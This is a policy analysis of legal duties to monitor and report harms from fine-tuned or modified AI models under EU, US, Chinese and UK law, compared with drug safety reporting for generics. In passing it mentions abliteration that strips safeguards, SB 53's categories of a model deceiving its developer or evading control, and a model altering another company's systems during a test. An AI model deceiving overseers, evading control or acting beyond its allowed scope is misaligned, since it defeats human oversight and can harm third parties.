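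Another provision requires the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI model to agree in writing on the information and help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. Read literally, the provision would require the developer of an open-weight general-purpose model to make an agreement with every firm that downloads it for a high-risk product. A standard licence might contain some of the necessary terms, but the developer could hardly give technical help to thousands of firms it doesn't know.

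Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned the sale of AI systems intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards and foreseeably produce such material without significant technical modification. If a company releases an image generator with adequate safeguards and someone else later removes them with considerable technical effort, the removal would not put the company in breach. A business that sold the altered version as part of an AI system could be in breach, however little compute the alteration took.

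### Who pays when a modified model injures someone?

The Commission's guidelines do not apply to liability law. In 2024 the EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive to replace a law from 1985. Each member state must write it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The maker of a defective product must compensate people for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data files. Liability is strict, so victims don't have to prove that the maker was careless.

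Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market becomes liable as a manufacturer. A change is substantial if product safety law treats it as such. Where that law sets no threshold, a change is substantial under the Directive if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

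This test could cover modifiers whom the one-third rule does not. Suppose a firm uses 10^22 FLOP to turn a general model into a health adviser, and the training accidentally removes the model's warnings about dangerous drug combinations. The firm has added a risk, so a court could hold it liable for injuries even though it is not the provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act.

Courts will have to settle difficult questions about how these rules apply to fine-tuned models. A modifier can avoid liability by showing that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This is easier to show for a car with a new exhaust and faulty brakes than for a neural network, where fine-tuning can change every weight and investigators may be unable to say which change caused a bad answer. Under the foresight condition, an original developer that has carefully assessed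 the effects of harmful fine-tuning may also find it harder to argue that such a change was substantial and made someone else responsible. It could still argue that the defect did not exist when it released the model.

The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a free derivative is therefore not liable under it, but a company that builds the derivative into a product it sells is liable for the whole product, including defects caused by the hobbyist's mistakes. The company has a reason to test the derivative, because it can't pass the cost back to the hobbyist. It is less clear whether the exclusion covers a large developer that publishes weights for free and earns money by hosting the same model, since the free release may be part of its business.

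Victims must still show that the product was defective and caused their injury. The Directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and presume a defect if they refuse. Courts can also relax the burden of proof when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to meet. Victims can benefit from these powers only once they have identified a defendant.

### Enforcement since August 2026

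The duties on providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, test models, require changes, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before August 2025, such as Llama-3.1-8B, the model on which UltraMedical is based, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

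The Commission used its power to demand information within weeks of gaining it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the EU authorities, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and its recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

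In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies to its requests. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were among the recipients. A request does not imply that a company has broken the law. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders can't tell whether it asked any open-weight developer how it monitors derivatives.

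After incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more orders to correct problems than large fines in the first year (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

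That article also describes the new ways to complain. Members of the public have a tool for reporting suspected violations by the systems that the AI Office supervises, but it does not cover the duties of model providers. Companies that build systems on someone else's model can complain about its provider through a separate channel. Employees and contractors can report anonymously. A patient who received dangerous advice from a modified medical model could therefore complain about the product but could not use the public tool to accuse the original developer of neglecting its duties.

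Supervision is also divided between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office handles general-purpose models. Under the European Union's amending law, it generally supervises a system only when the same corporate group made both the system and the model, though it also covers systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most other systems. For a product built on another company's open weights, the national authority would hold the evidence about the product and the AI Office the evidence about the original model. They would need to share this evidence to spot a fault that runs through a model family.

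### How the rules apply to the four cases

In Case A, a firm fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's service. The Commission decides case by case who has modified the model, and considers control of the weights an important factor. The developer keeps the weights, so it probably remains the provider. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer's monitoring and reporting duties would then extend to the fine-tuned version. The firm has duties of its own if it builds a high-risk system, and it may be liable if the product injures someone.

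Case B is harder because responsibility depends on numbers that outsiders rarely know. A firm that lightly fine-tunes open weights and sells an ordinary chatbot has no duty under the Act to monitor it for harm. A firm that trains the model heavily may cross the one-third compute threshold, as companies that specialise in coding models plausibly might. It would then have to report incidents only if the resulting model poses systemic risk. From the end of 2027, a firm selling a high-risk product must monitor it and report incidents regardless of how much compute it used. The Product Liability Directive covers both ordinary and high-risk products if the injury is a type it compensates.

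The anonymous uploader in Case C will almost never have duties. Abliteration and ordinary fine-tuning use far too little compute to trigger them, and sharing a model as a hobby may not count as the commercial activity required by the Act's definition of placing a model on the market. The hub does not take on the duties either. In the Commission's example, a developer who uploads a general-purpose model to another company's repository is its provider, and the repository's owner is not. If the original model poses systemic risk, its developer is therefore left to look for dangerous derivatives of it among the public files.

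In Case D, an organisation modifies a model and runs it privately. The Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. Even then, the organisation would become the provider of a new general-purpose model only if its modification exceeded the one-third threshold. From December 2027, an employer that privately adapts a model to rank job applicants would probably be the provider of a high-risk system and have to monitor it and report incidents. A criminal group that privately adapts a model for fraud would have no practical reason to comply, and the authorities would have no way of knowing that the model existed.

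## What do the United States, China and the United Kingdom require?

The main American laws on powerful AI models come from California and New York, and they apply to a small number of large developers. Congress is still debating federal rules. China regulates companies that offer AI services to the public, while Britain relies mostly on voluntary testing and criminal law.

### California's first attempt

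In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which dealt with derivative models more explicitly than later state laws, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The final text, *California Senate Bill SB1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It defined a "covered model derivative" to include an unmodified copy of such a model, a copy combined with other software, and a copy changed after training, for example by removing its safeguards.

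Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on all the duties that came with it. At 10^15 operations a second each, 10,000 processors would need about 35 days for that much training. Unlike the EU's one-third threshold, this figure did not rise with the compute used to train the original model. For an original trained with 10^27 operations, it would have been only 3 per cent of that total.

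When a modification fell below that figure, the original developer had different duties before and after release. Before release, it had to test whether derivatives that other people might make posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and it could not publish the model if they did. After release, it had 72 hours to report a safety incident affecting the model or "any covered model derivatives controlled by the developer". If a stranger had downloaded the weights and adapted them to attack power stations, the developer should have considered that possibility in advance, but it would probably not have had to report the attack.

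The duty to be able to shut models down had the same limit. In *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis of an earlier version of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain a kill switch.

The final wording may also have left out most fine-tuned models by mistake. The June version counted any fine-tune below 3×10^25 operations as a derivative, but the final bill also required the fine-tuning to have cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the final bill might not have counted a fine-tune costing a few thousand dollars as a derivative.

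Newsom argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the law he signed a year later, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations.

### What SB 53 covers

That law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Shortly before the final vote, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as much narrower than its predecessor (*SB 53*, 2025). Legislators had dropped a requirement for independent audits, excluded models below the compute threshold, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

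The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must also publish its approach to managing catastrophic risks and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

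The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or modifies or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises. This means a single incident in which the model contributes materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
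- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A frontier developer must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office, which keeps the reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

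These categories fit derivatives poorly. Most open-weight licences allow modification, so a harmful fine-tune would usually be an authorised modification. A licence that forbids removing safeguards might change that, but a court would have to decide. The catastrophic-risk category is more likely to apply. The law's definition of deploying a model includes making it available for "use, modification, copying", which describes publishing its weights. If a derivative then helped someone to kill more than 50 people, the original developer would probably have to report it.

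Most harm from derivatives is likely to be on a much smaller scale. If UltraMedical, the medical model that lost most of its safety in fine-tuning, gave a patient fatal advice, nobody would have a duty to report the death under SB 53. Its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, is also far too small. Meta trained that model on about 15 trillion tokens, and a common estimate is six operations per weight per token:

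6 × (8×10^9) × (1.5×10^13) ≈ 7×10^23 operations

This is about 1/140 of the threshold. The law also doesn't require developers to look for incidents in other people's derivatives. Large developers must publicly describe how they identify incidents, but they choose the method.

### Whose modification counts?

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post written before the bill passed, warned that the bill did not specify who made the modifications, so the original developer might be fined for changes made by strangers, who could be anonymous if the weights were open. The post proposed adding a sentence to exclude modifications by unaffiliated third parties, but the enacted law contains no such sentence.

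A stranger's modification still probably does not trigger the duty. A developer must publish the report before or when it deploys the modified version, and it does not deploy a file that someone else uploads. It also could not meet a deadline tied to a release it knew nothing about. But this argument depends on the word "deploying", and a regulator might read the provision more broadly if a dangerous derivative became popular.

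It is less clear whether people who fine-tune a frontier model become frontier developers under SB 53. *More on SB 53* argued that they have no obligations, because the law covers only a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to train a frontier model. A reader replied that the compute total must include both "the original training run" and later fine-tuning, and asked why this would not apply to someone fine-tuning another company's model.

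Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 9×10^25 operations, and a second company trains it for another 2×10^25. The total is 1.1×10^26, which makes the result a frontier model. If the first company had done all the training, it would clearly be a frontier developer. But if only a company's own compute counts, neither company is a frontier developer, and nobody has to report incidents involving the model. If the original model's compute also counts toward the second company's total, the second company is a frontier developer.

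If the original model's training compute counts towards the modifier's total, a student who spent an hour fine-tuning a model already above the threshold would become a frontier developer. That is hard to reconcile with the legislature's stated wish to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The phrase "the person has used" also suggests that only the modifier's own compute counts. However, the law counts the modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" and does not require that model to be the developer's own.

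Lawyers have not treated the question as settled. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the two states' laws by the law firm Cooley, advises companies that fine-tune or otherwise materially modify frontier models to check whether New York's law covers them. That law uses nearly the same definition as California's. The answer matters most to large companies outside the AI industry, because the $500 million test counts all revenue. *More on SB 53* cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies had sales above that level in 2024. If the original model's compute counts toward the total for a company that fine-tunes it, a bank or supermarket chain that fine-tuned a frontier model could have the same duties as OpenAI.

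California's Department of Technology must recommend any needed changes to these definitions by January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether people can tell in advance if the law covers them, so it has a chance to resolve the question.

### New York's shorter deadline

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it close to SB 53, with the same thresholds for compute and revenue. According to *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide from the insurance publisher IRMI, it also has the same clause about modifications "the developer applies", so the doubt about fine-tuners extends to New York.

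The earlier version could also have covered models made by distilling a frontier model, but Cooley reports that the amendments removed that provision. They also removed a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The two states differ most on incident reports:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
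| When the deadline starts | Developer learns of the incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in it | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief in it |
| Imminent danger to life | No separate deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Derivatives | Only those the developer controls | No specific rule | No specific rule |

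The "reasonable belief" wording could matter for open-weight models, because their developers often learn of incidents from outsiders. If a security company published good evidence that hackers had used a modified frontier model to cause a catastrophe, the New York deadline could run from when the developer read the report. In California, the developer might argue that it had not yet discovered an incident involving its own model.

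New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Large developers must also register with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of its costs. This is a small example of the shared-cost remedy for free riding, though the money funds the regulator rather than a testing programme. The office can make rules requiring additional reports, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It might be able to ask developers what they know about derivatives without a new law.

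### Federal proposals

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary system of government review. It directed agencies to design classified tests of models' hacking abilities and use them to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this system to create a compulsory licence. It contains nothing about open weights or modified models.

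The agencies' detailed framework exempts open-weight models, according to three unnamed people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

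MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, criticised the exemption. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 had altered an outside company's systems during a security test, and Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor. MacCarthy saw no reason why publishing the weights should exempt the successor from the same testing. The government's tests measure hacking ability, which derivatives mostly inherit, so they are useful for open-weight models too. People often object that testing these models is pointless because anyone can strip out their safeguards, which is a reasonable argument against relying on tests of refusals. Publication is irreversible, so the government has more to gain from testing an open-weight model beforehand than from testing a closed one.

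CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX made a further voluntary commitment to hire an external auditor by the end of December to monitor model safety. Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI have published open weights, but the announced milestones concern the companies' own controls and do not mention derivatives.

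In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block a model's release, and the company could challenge the decision in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in mid-September that the senators had published no text. The reported terms would override state AI laws but don't cover open weights or modifications, so a federal law could replace SB 53 and the RAISE Act without settling the questions those two laws leave open.

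The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make government review compulsory. It is before two House committees. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news service, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before releasing it and again before deploying it after "substantial modifications". The agency would have 30 days to evaluate the model and could take 30 more. MeriTalk did not report whether the duty would apply to someone who modifies another company's open weights. If it did, the agency might have to review many small changes. If it didn't, a company could avoid a second review by leaving the modification to an unrelated firm.

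Gottheimer is also a sponsor of the China FIREWALL Act, which would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies buying software that relies on them. It would therefore affect firms that build on those models, and agencies would need to know which model a product uses to enforce it.

Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it builds on an Anthropic framework for developers of very large models with annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Developers would report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Baker Botts' summary does not mention open weights or modifications, but the financial thresholds alone would exclude nearly everyone who modifies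 existing models.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, is closest to the state laws. It would require frontier developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), and would require annual independent audits of large developers. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Trahan is rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

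None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Any that have not passed when the new Congress convenes in January, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, will lapse and have to be reintroduced. A draft statute by Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, shows one way to clarify who is responsible for a modified model. It treats a person who "fine-tunes or otherwise substantially modifies the weights" as the developer of the resulting model.

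### China and the United Kingdom

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide a service to the public in mainland China, regardless of the model's origin or how much compute was used to train it. A company that fine-tunes Qwen and sells a chatbot in Shanghai is responsible for what the chatbot produces. If the company discovers illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the problem (for example, by retraining the model) and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law with its service, keep records of these cases and report them. Services capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the government.

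These duties are closer to continuous monitoring of derivatives than anything in SB 53, but they serve censorship as well as safety, because illegal content in China includes political speech. The measures exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so they do not require Moonshot to monitor what an American firm does with a downloaded copy of Kimi. China's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024, does recognise that flaws in a foundation model can pass to models built on it.

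The United Kingdom has no general law requiring those who develop or modify AI models to monitor them. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models, largely by agreement with their developers, and can examine open-weight models without anyone's permission. The Online Safety Act 2023 places duties on services where people share or search for content, so training or modifying a model does not by itself create duties under the Act.

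British lawmakers have been more specific about one kind of derivative. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet, reported that offenders were fine-tuning openly available image generators to produce them. In February 2025 the government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning a tool made or adapted to create such images. The maximum sentence was five years in prison.

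This offence depends on the model's purpose, so a small fine-tune on a home computer is enough. It covers people who publish such a model or only possess one. But it punishes conduct that the police already know about and does not require anyone to look for it. Testing whether an ordinary model can produce the images is also legally risky, because if the model does produce one, the tester has created an illegal image. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let authorised developers and child-protection organisations carry out such tests.

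### How the state laws apply to the four cases

Only SB 53 is in force today, and the RAISE Act will add its shorter deadline in January. Neither applies to models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so they exclude many of the small open models that are easiest to fine-tune.

In Case A, a firm fine-tunes a closed model through its developer's service. If the original is a frontier model, the developer has to report critical safety incidents involving it, and probably also those involving the customer's version, which the developer trains and runs. Each customer's version needs a new transparency report if it counts as substantially modified, and large developers set their own criteria for that. The customer might also have duties on the inheritance reading, because the law covers a person who "initiated the training".

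The firm in Case B, which sells a product built on open weights, has no duties if only its own compute counts. If the original model's compute also counts, the firm must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, and it must also publish a framework if its revenue is above $500 million. The firm's host has no duties merely for running the model, even though it may be able to read every request.

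Someone who anonymously uploads a modified frontier model, as in Case C, faces the same uncertainty in theory. Under the inheritance reading, the uploader would have to publish a website address and contact details, but the state would struggle to enforce this against someone it can't identify. The hub did not train the model and has no duty to report. A researcher who finds a dangerous upload can use California's public reporting channel, but the discovery will rarely qualify as a critical safety incident until the model causes serious harm.

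In Case D, an organisation modifies a model and runs it privately. It does not have to publish a transparency report, because it has not made the model available to anyone else. A large frontier developer must still summarise for the state the risks from using its own frontier models internally. Any other organisation would have to report an incident only if its fine-tuning had made it a frontier developer. The state would usually have to rely on the organisation to disclose that the model exists.

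## How are generic and biosimilar medicines monitored after approval?

Few of the AI laws described so far oblige someone who modifies a model to report the harm it does. Medicines law has long placed that duty on companies that copy other companies' drugs. According to *The Generic Drug Trilemma* (Hemel and Ouellette, 2022), off-patent drugs account for more than 90 per cent of the prescriptions that American pharmacies fill each year. A generic contains the same active ingredient as an earlier medicine, usually a brand-name drug, which is called its reference product. A biosimilar is a close but inexact copy of a biologic, a large and complex medicine, such as insulin, typically made from living material.

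### How a company shows that its copy is equivalent

The first company to sell a drug in the United States must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. Hemel and Ouellette cite an estimate that the clinical trials cost $114 million on average, in 2013 dollars. A generic maker can rely on those trials instead of repeating them, once any period of exclusive data use by the brand's maker has ended. It must show that its product is "bioequivalent", meaning that the active ingredient reaches the place where it acts at about the same rate and in about the same quantity as in the original.

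In the usual test for a pill, a few dozen healthy volunteers take each product on different occasions while researchers measure the drug in their blood. For both total exposure over time and peak concentration, the researchers divide the generic's average by the reference product's. The FDA normally requires the 90 per cent confidence interval for each ratio to lie between 0.80 and 1.25.

A generic whose peak blood concentration is 97 per cent of the brand's, with a confidence interval from 91 to 103 per cent, would pass. A generic with a peak of 88 per cent and an interval from 79 to 98 per cent would fail, even though 88 per cent is within the limits, because the study has not ruled out a true value below 80 per cent.

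Trials in patients generally support this approach. *Generic versus brand-name drugs used in cardiovascular diseases* combined 32 trials and found no significant difference in mild or moderate side effects, but the trials' 2,407 participants were far too few to reveal a rare harm.

### Why dangers can emerge decades later

A bioequivalence study shows that two products deliver the same ingredient, but it provides no new evidence about that ingredient's rare or delayed effects. The original trials may also have missed these effects because they were limited in size and length and often excluded the frailest patients. Most evidence about them therefore comes from ordinary use of the drug, which continues long after generics arrive.

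By then, the brand's maker has less reason to look. GaBI Online's *Black-box safety warnings and the future of generic drug liability* (2012), which draws on an article by the physicians Aaron Kesselheim, Jerry Avorn and Jeremy Greene, notes that brand-name companies usually cut spending on a drug sharply once it faces generic competition, including spending on safety. Few generic firms routinely carry out rigorous safety evaluations of their own. The article lists seven drugs that received a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, after generics had entered the market:

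| Drug | Approved | Boxed warning | Years between | What led to the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promethazine (injected) | 1956 | 2009, gangrene | 53 | Lawsuits |
| Indomethacin | 1965 | 2005, cardiovascular death | 40 | Trials of a newer class of painkiller |
| Haloperidol | 1967 | 2008, deaths among elderly dementia patients | 41 | Government-sponsored studies |
| Droperidol | 1970 | 2001, dangerous heart rhythms | 31 | Accumulated reports of harm |
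| Disopyramide | 1977 | 1996, higher mortality | 19 | Publicly funded trial of other heart drugs |
| Metoclopramide | 1980 | 2009, involuntary movements | 29 | Lawsuits |
| Fluoxetine | 1987 | 2004, suicidal thinking in young people | 17 | Lawsuits that exposed suppressed trial results |

Of the warnings listed, only droperidol's came mainly from reports by patients, doctors and companies. The list is short, and reports may have helped prompt some of the lawsuits and studies, but it suggests that a reporting system works best alongside independent research. An AI developer that has moved on to newer models may similarly stop studying an old one while people still use its derivatives.

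### One report's path from patient to regulator

Suppose a woman taking a generic epilepsy drug goes to hospital with liver failure, and the drug's label mentions only raised liver enzymes. Her doctor may report this to the FDA but normally doesn't have to. But if the doctor calls the company, it must act.

Section 314.80 of the US drug regulations (eCFR, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*) requires companies to report adverse drug experiences, which it defines as any harmful events associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related". Section 314.98 (FindLaw, *Postmarketing reports*) applies the same duties to every company with an approved generic. A company therefore doesn't have to decide whether its drug caused a patient's liver failure before reporting it. But under the EU's Code of Practice, an AI developer's reporting deadline starts only when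 the developer knows or has good reason to suspect that its model contributed to the harm.

The liver failure is serious because it put the patient in hospital. It is also "unexpected" because it is more severe than anything on the label. When an event meets both conditions, the company must report it within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information. It must then investigate promptly and send any new information within 15 days of getting it.

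A medicine's label may name a distributor that didn't apply for the approval. The distributor can send a safety report directly to the FDA or pass it to the approval holder within five days. The holder then has 15 days to submit it, so the FDA may receive it up to 20 days after the distributor did.

An adverse event report identifies the patient by a code and gives the patient's age, sex and weight, along with the drug, dose and dates of treatment. It has fields for the lot number and the National Drug Code, which identifies the company and package. It also records whether the reaction faded when the patient stopped the drug and whether it returned when the patient started again. If both happened, the drug is much more likely to be the cause.

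If the label had already listed liver failure, the company would have put the event in a periodic report instead. Companies must file these reports every quarter for three years after approval and every year after that. Each one includes a summary, an analysis of the urgent reports, and a list of any action the company took. Companies must keep their records for ten years. If a company fails to report, the FDA can stop it selling the drug by withdrawing its approval, but someone who anonymously uploads a modified AI model has no approval to withdraw.

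The rule also reduces the legal risk of knowing about a problem. A report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company may deny that it did, though lawyers can still use what the company knew against it.

### What regulators can learn from the reports

The report enters the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). The FDA opened a public dashboard for FAERS in March 2026. In *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, Lakhan (2026) counted 32.8 million reports in total on the first day. More than two million now arrive each year.

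Safety staff look for combinations of drug and reaction that appear more often than expected. One common calculation compares proportions. If 30 of the 1,000 reports about a drug mention liver failure, and one per cent of the reports about all other drugs do, the ratio is:

(30 / 1,000) / 0.01 = 3

A ratio of three is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't mean the drug triples the risk. FAERS has no reliable count of how many people took each drug, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from it alone. Publicity or a lawsuit can also produce a burst of reports. Lakhan adds that many reports lack basic facts, and that 38.5 per cent give no age. A company that hosts an AI model can count the requests it handles, so it could calculate rates if its users reported harm.

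According to FDA's *FYs 2013 - 2017 Regulatory Science Report*, the agency's Office of Generic Drugs does its own monitoring for unexpected differences between a generic and its reference product, using adverse event reports, published literature, insurance claims and other sources. Its staff also review the evidence behind the generic's approval, including how the company makes it and how the body absorbs it.

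### Did the brand or the generic cause the harm?

When a doctor prescribes a drug by its brand name, the pharmacist may supply a generic. As of September 2019, 19 American states required pharmacists to substitute generics and the others allowed it, according to Hemel and Ouellette. The pharmacy may also change suppliers between refills. A doctor who later reports a reaction may know only the brand name, so the brand's maker may receive a report about another company's pill.

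Bohn, Kortepeter and colleagues (2015), in *Patterns in spontaneous adverse event reporting among branded and generic antiepileptic drugs*, examined reports on five epilepsy drugs before and after generics arrived. Brand-name companies sent most of the reports, and generic companies sent few even when their products made up more than 90 per cent of prescriptions. The researchers read the written accounts in 2,500 reports and could not tell in 84 per cent of them whether the patient had taken a brand or a generic. They identified a generic in 16 per cent and a brand in less than one per cent.

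*Comparison of brand versus generic antiepileptic drug adverse event reporting rates* (2017) found that generics accounted for 27, 41 and 32 per cent of the adverse event reports on three epilepsy drugs. This is compatible with Bohn and colleagues' finding, because a report about a generic can come from someone other than the company that made it.

The public version of FAERS omits some useful details. In *An Algorithm to Identify Generic Drugs in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting*, Iyer, Marimuthu and colleagues (2017) tried to classify 1,237 reports on three drugs by looking for a manufacturer's name, an approval number, or the word "generic" or "brand". They could not classify 37 per cent. When they checked a sample against the original case files, 95.3 per cent of the drugs they had identified as generics were generics, as were 20.9 per cent of those they had not.

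Chao, Skup and colleagues (2015), in *Nomenclature and Traceability Debate for Biosimilars*, tried to estimate the effect on apparent safety by comparing FAERS with an insurance database that identifies each product by its National Drug Code. In FAERS, the rate of reported harm per prescription rose to about ten times the generic rate for brand-name levetiracetam, an epilepsy drug, and to about four times the generic rate for brand-name enoxaparin, a blood thinner. In the insurance data, the ratio of brand to generic harm stayed nearly constant for both drugs.

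A simple calculation shows how much misattribution it would take to produce a tenfold gap. Suppose the brand has 10 per cent of prescriptions, the products are equally safe, and people report every harm at the same rate. Of 100 reports, 10 belong to the brand and 90 to generics. If reporters blame the brand for a share m of the generic cases, the ratio of the apparent rates is:

(1 + 9m) / (1 − m)

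This equals 10 when m is about 0.47, so reporters would have to blame the brand for nearly half of the generic cases. But the assumption of equal reporting is doubtful. If people report fewer of the harms from generics, the gap could appear with much less misattribution, and Chao and colleagues' comparison doesn't show which explanation is right. Five of the seven researchers worked for AbbVie, which sells the brand-name biologic Humira and had a commercial interest in distinct names for biosimilars.

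Misattribution matters a great deal when one manufacturer is at fault, but little when the active ingredient causes the harm, because all the products share it and regulators can pool the reports. A study publicised by Indiana University's Kelley School of Business matched 2,443 drugs made in the United States and in emerging economies, mainly India, by ingredient, dosage form and route of administration, then compared reports of severe harm. The researchers considered identifying where each drug was made one of the study's main achievements, because companies don't disclose it clearly.

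### How the EU assesses an ingredient once for everyone

Generic makers in the European Union must also pass on reports of individual suspected reactions, within 15 days if they are serious. But they don't normally have to write periodic safety update reports, in which a company weighs all the evidence about a drug's benefits and risks. *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)*, guidance from the European Medicines Agency, describes exceptions. The agency keeps a legally binding list of active ingredients that shows when reports are due and whether generic makers must submit them too. Regulators can also ask any generic maker for a report at any time.

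Without the exemption, 30 companies selling the same ingredient would submit 30 reports that mostly reviewed the same published studies. Instead, regulators collect the reports they need and assess all products with that ingredient together, even if companies sell them under different names in different countries. Each company involved receives the same assessment, including data that its competitors submitted, but may not use the data for any other purpose. AI companies that hesitate to share incident records with rivals might agree to share them under a similar restriction.

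Generic makers avoid most of the paperwork, but the assessment's result applies even to products whose makers submitted nothing. According to an agency notice carried by Wired-Gov, if the assessment leads to a change in the terms of approval, makers of generics with the same ingredient must apply to change theirs too.

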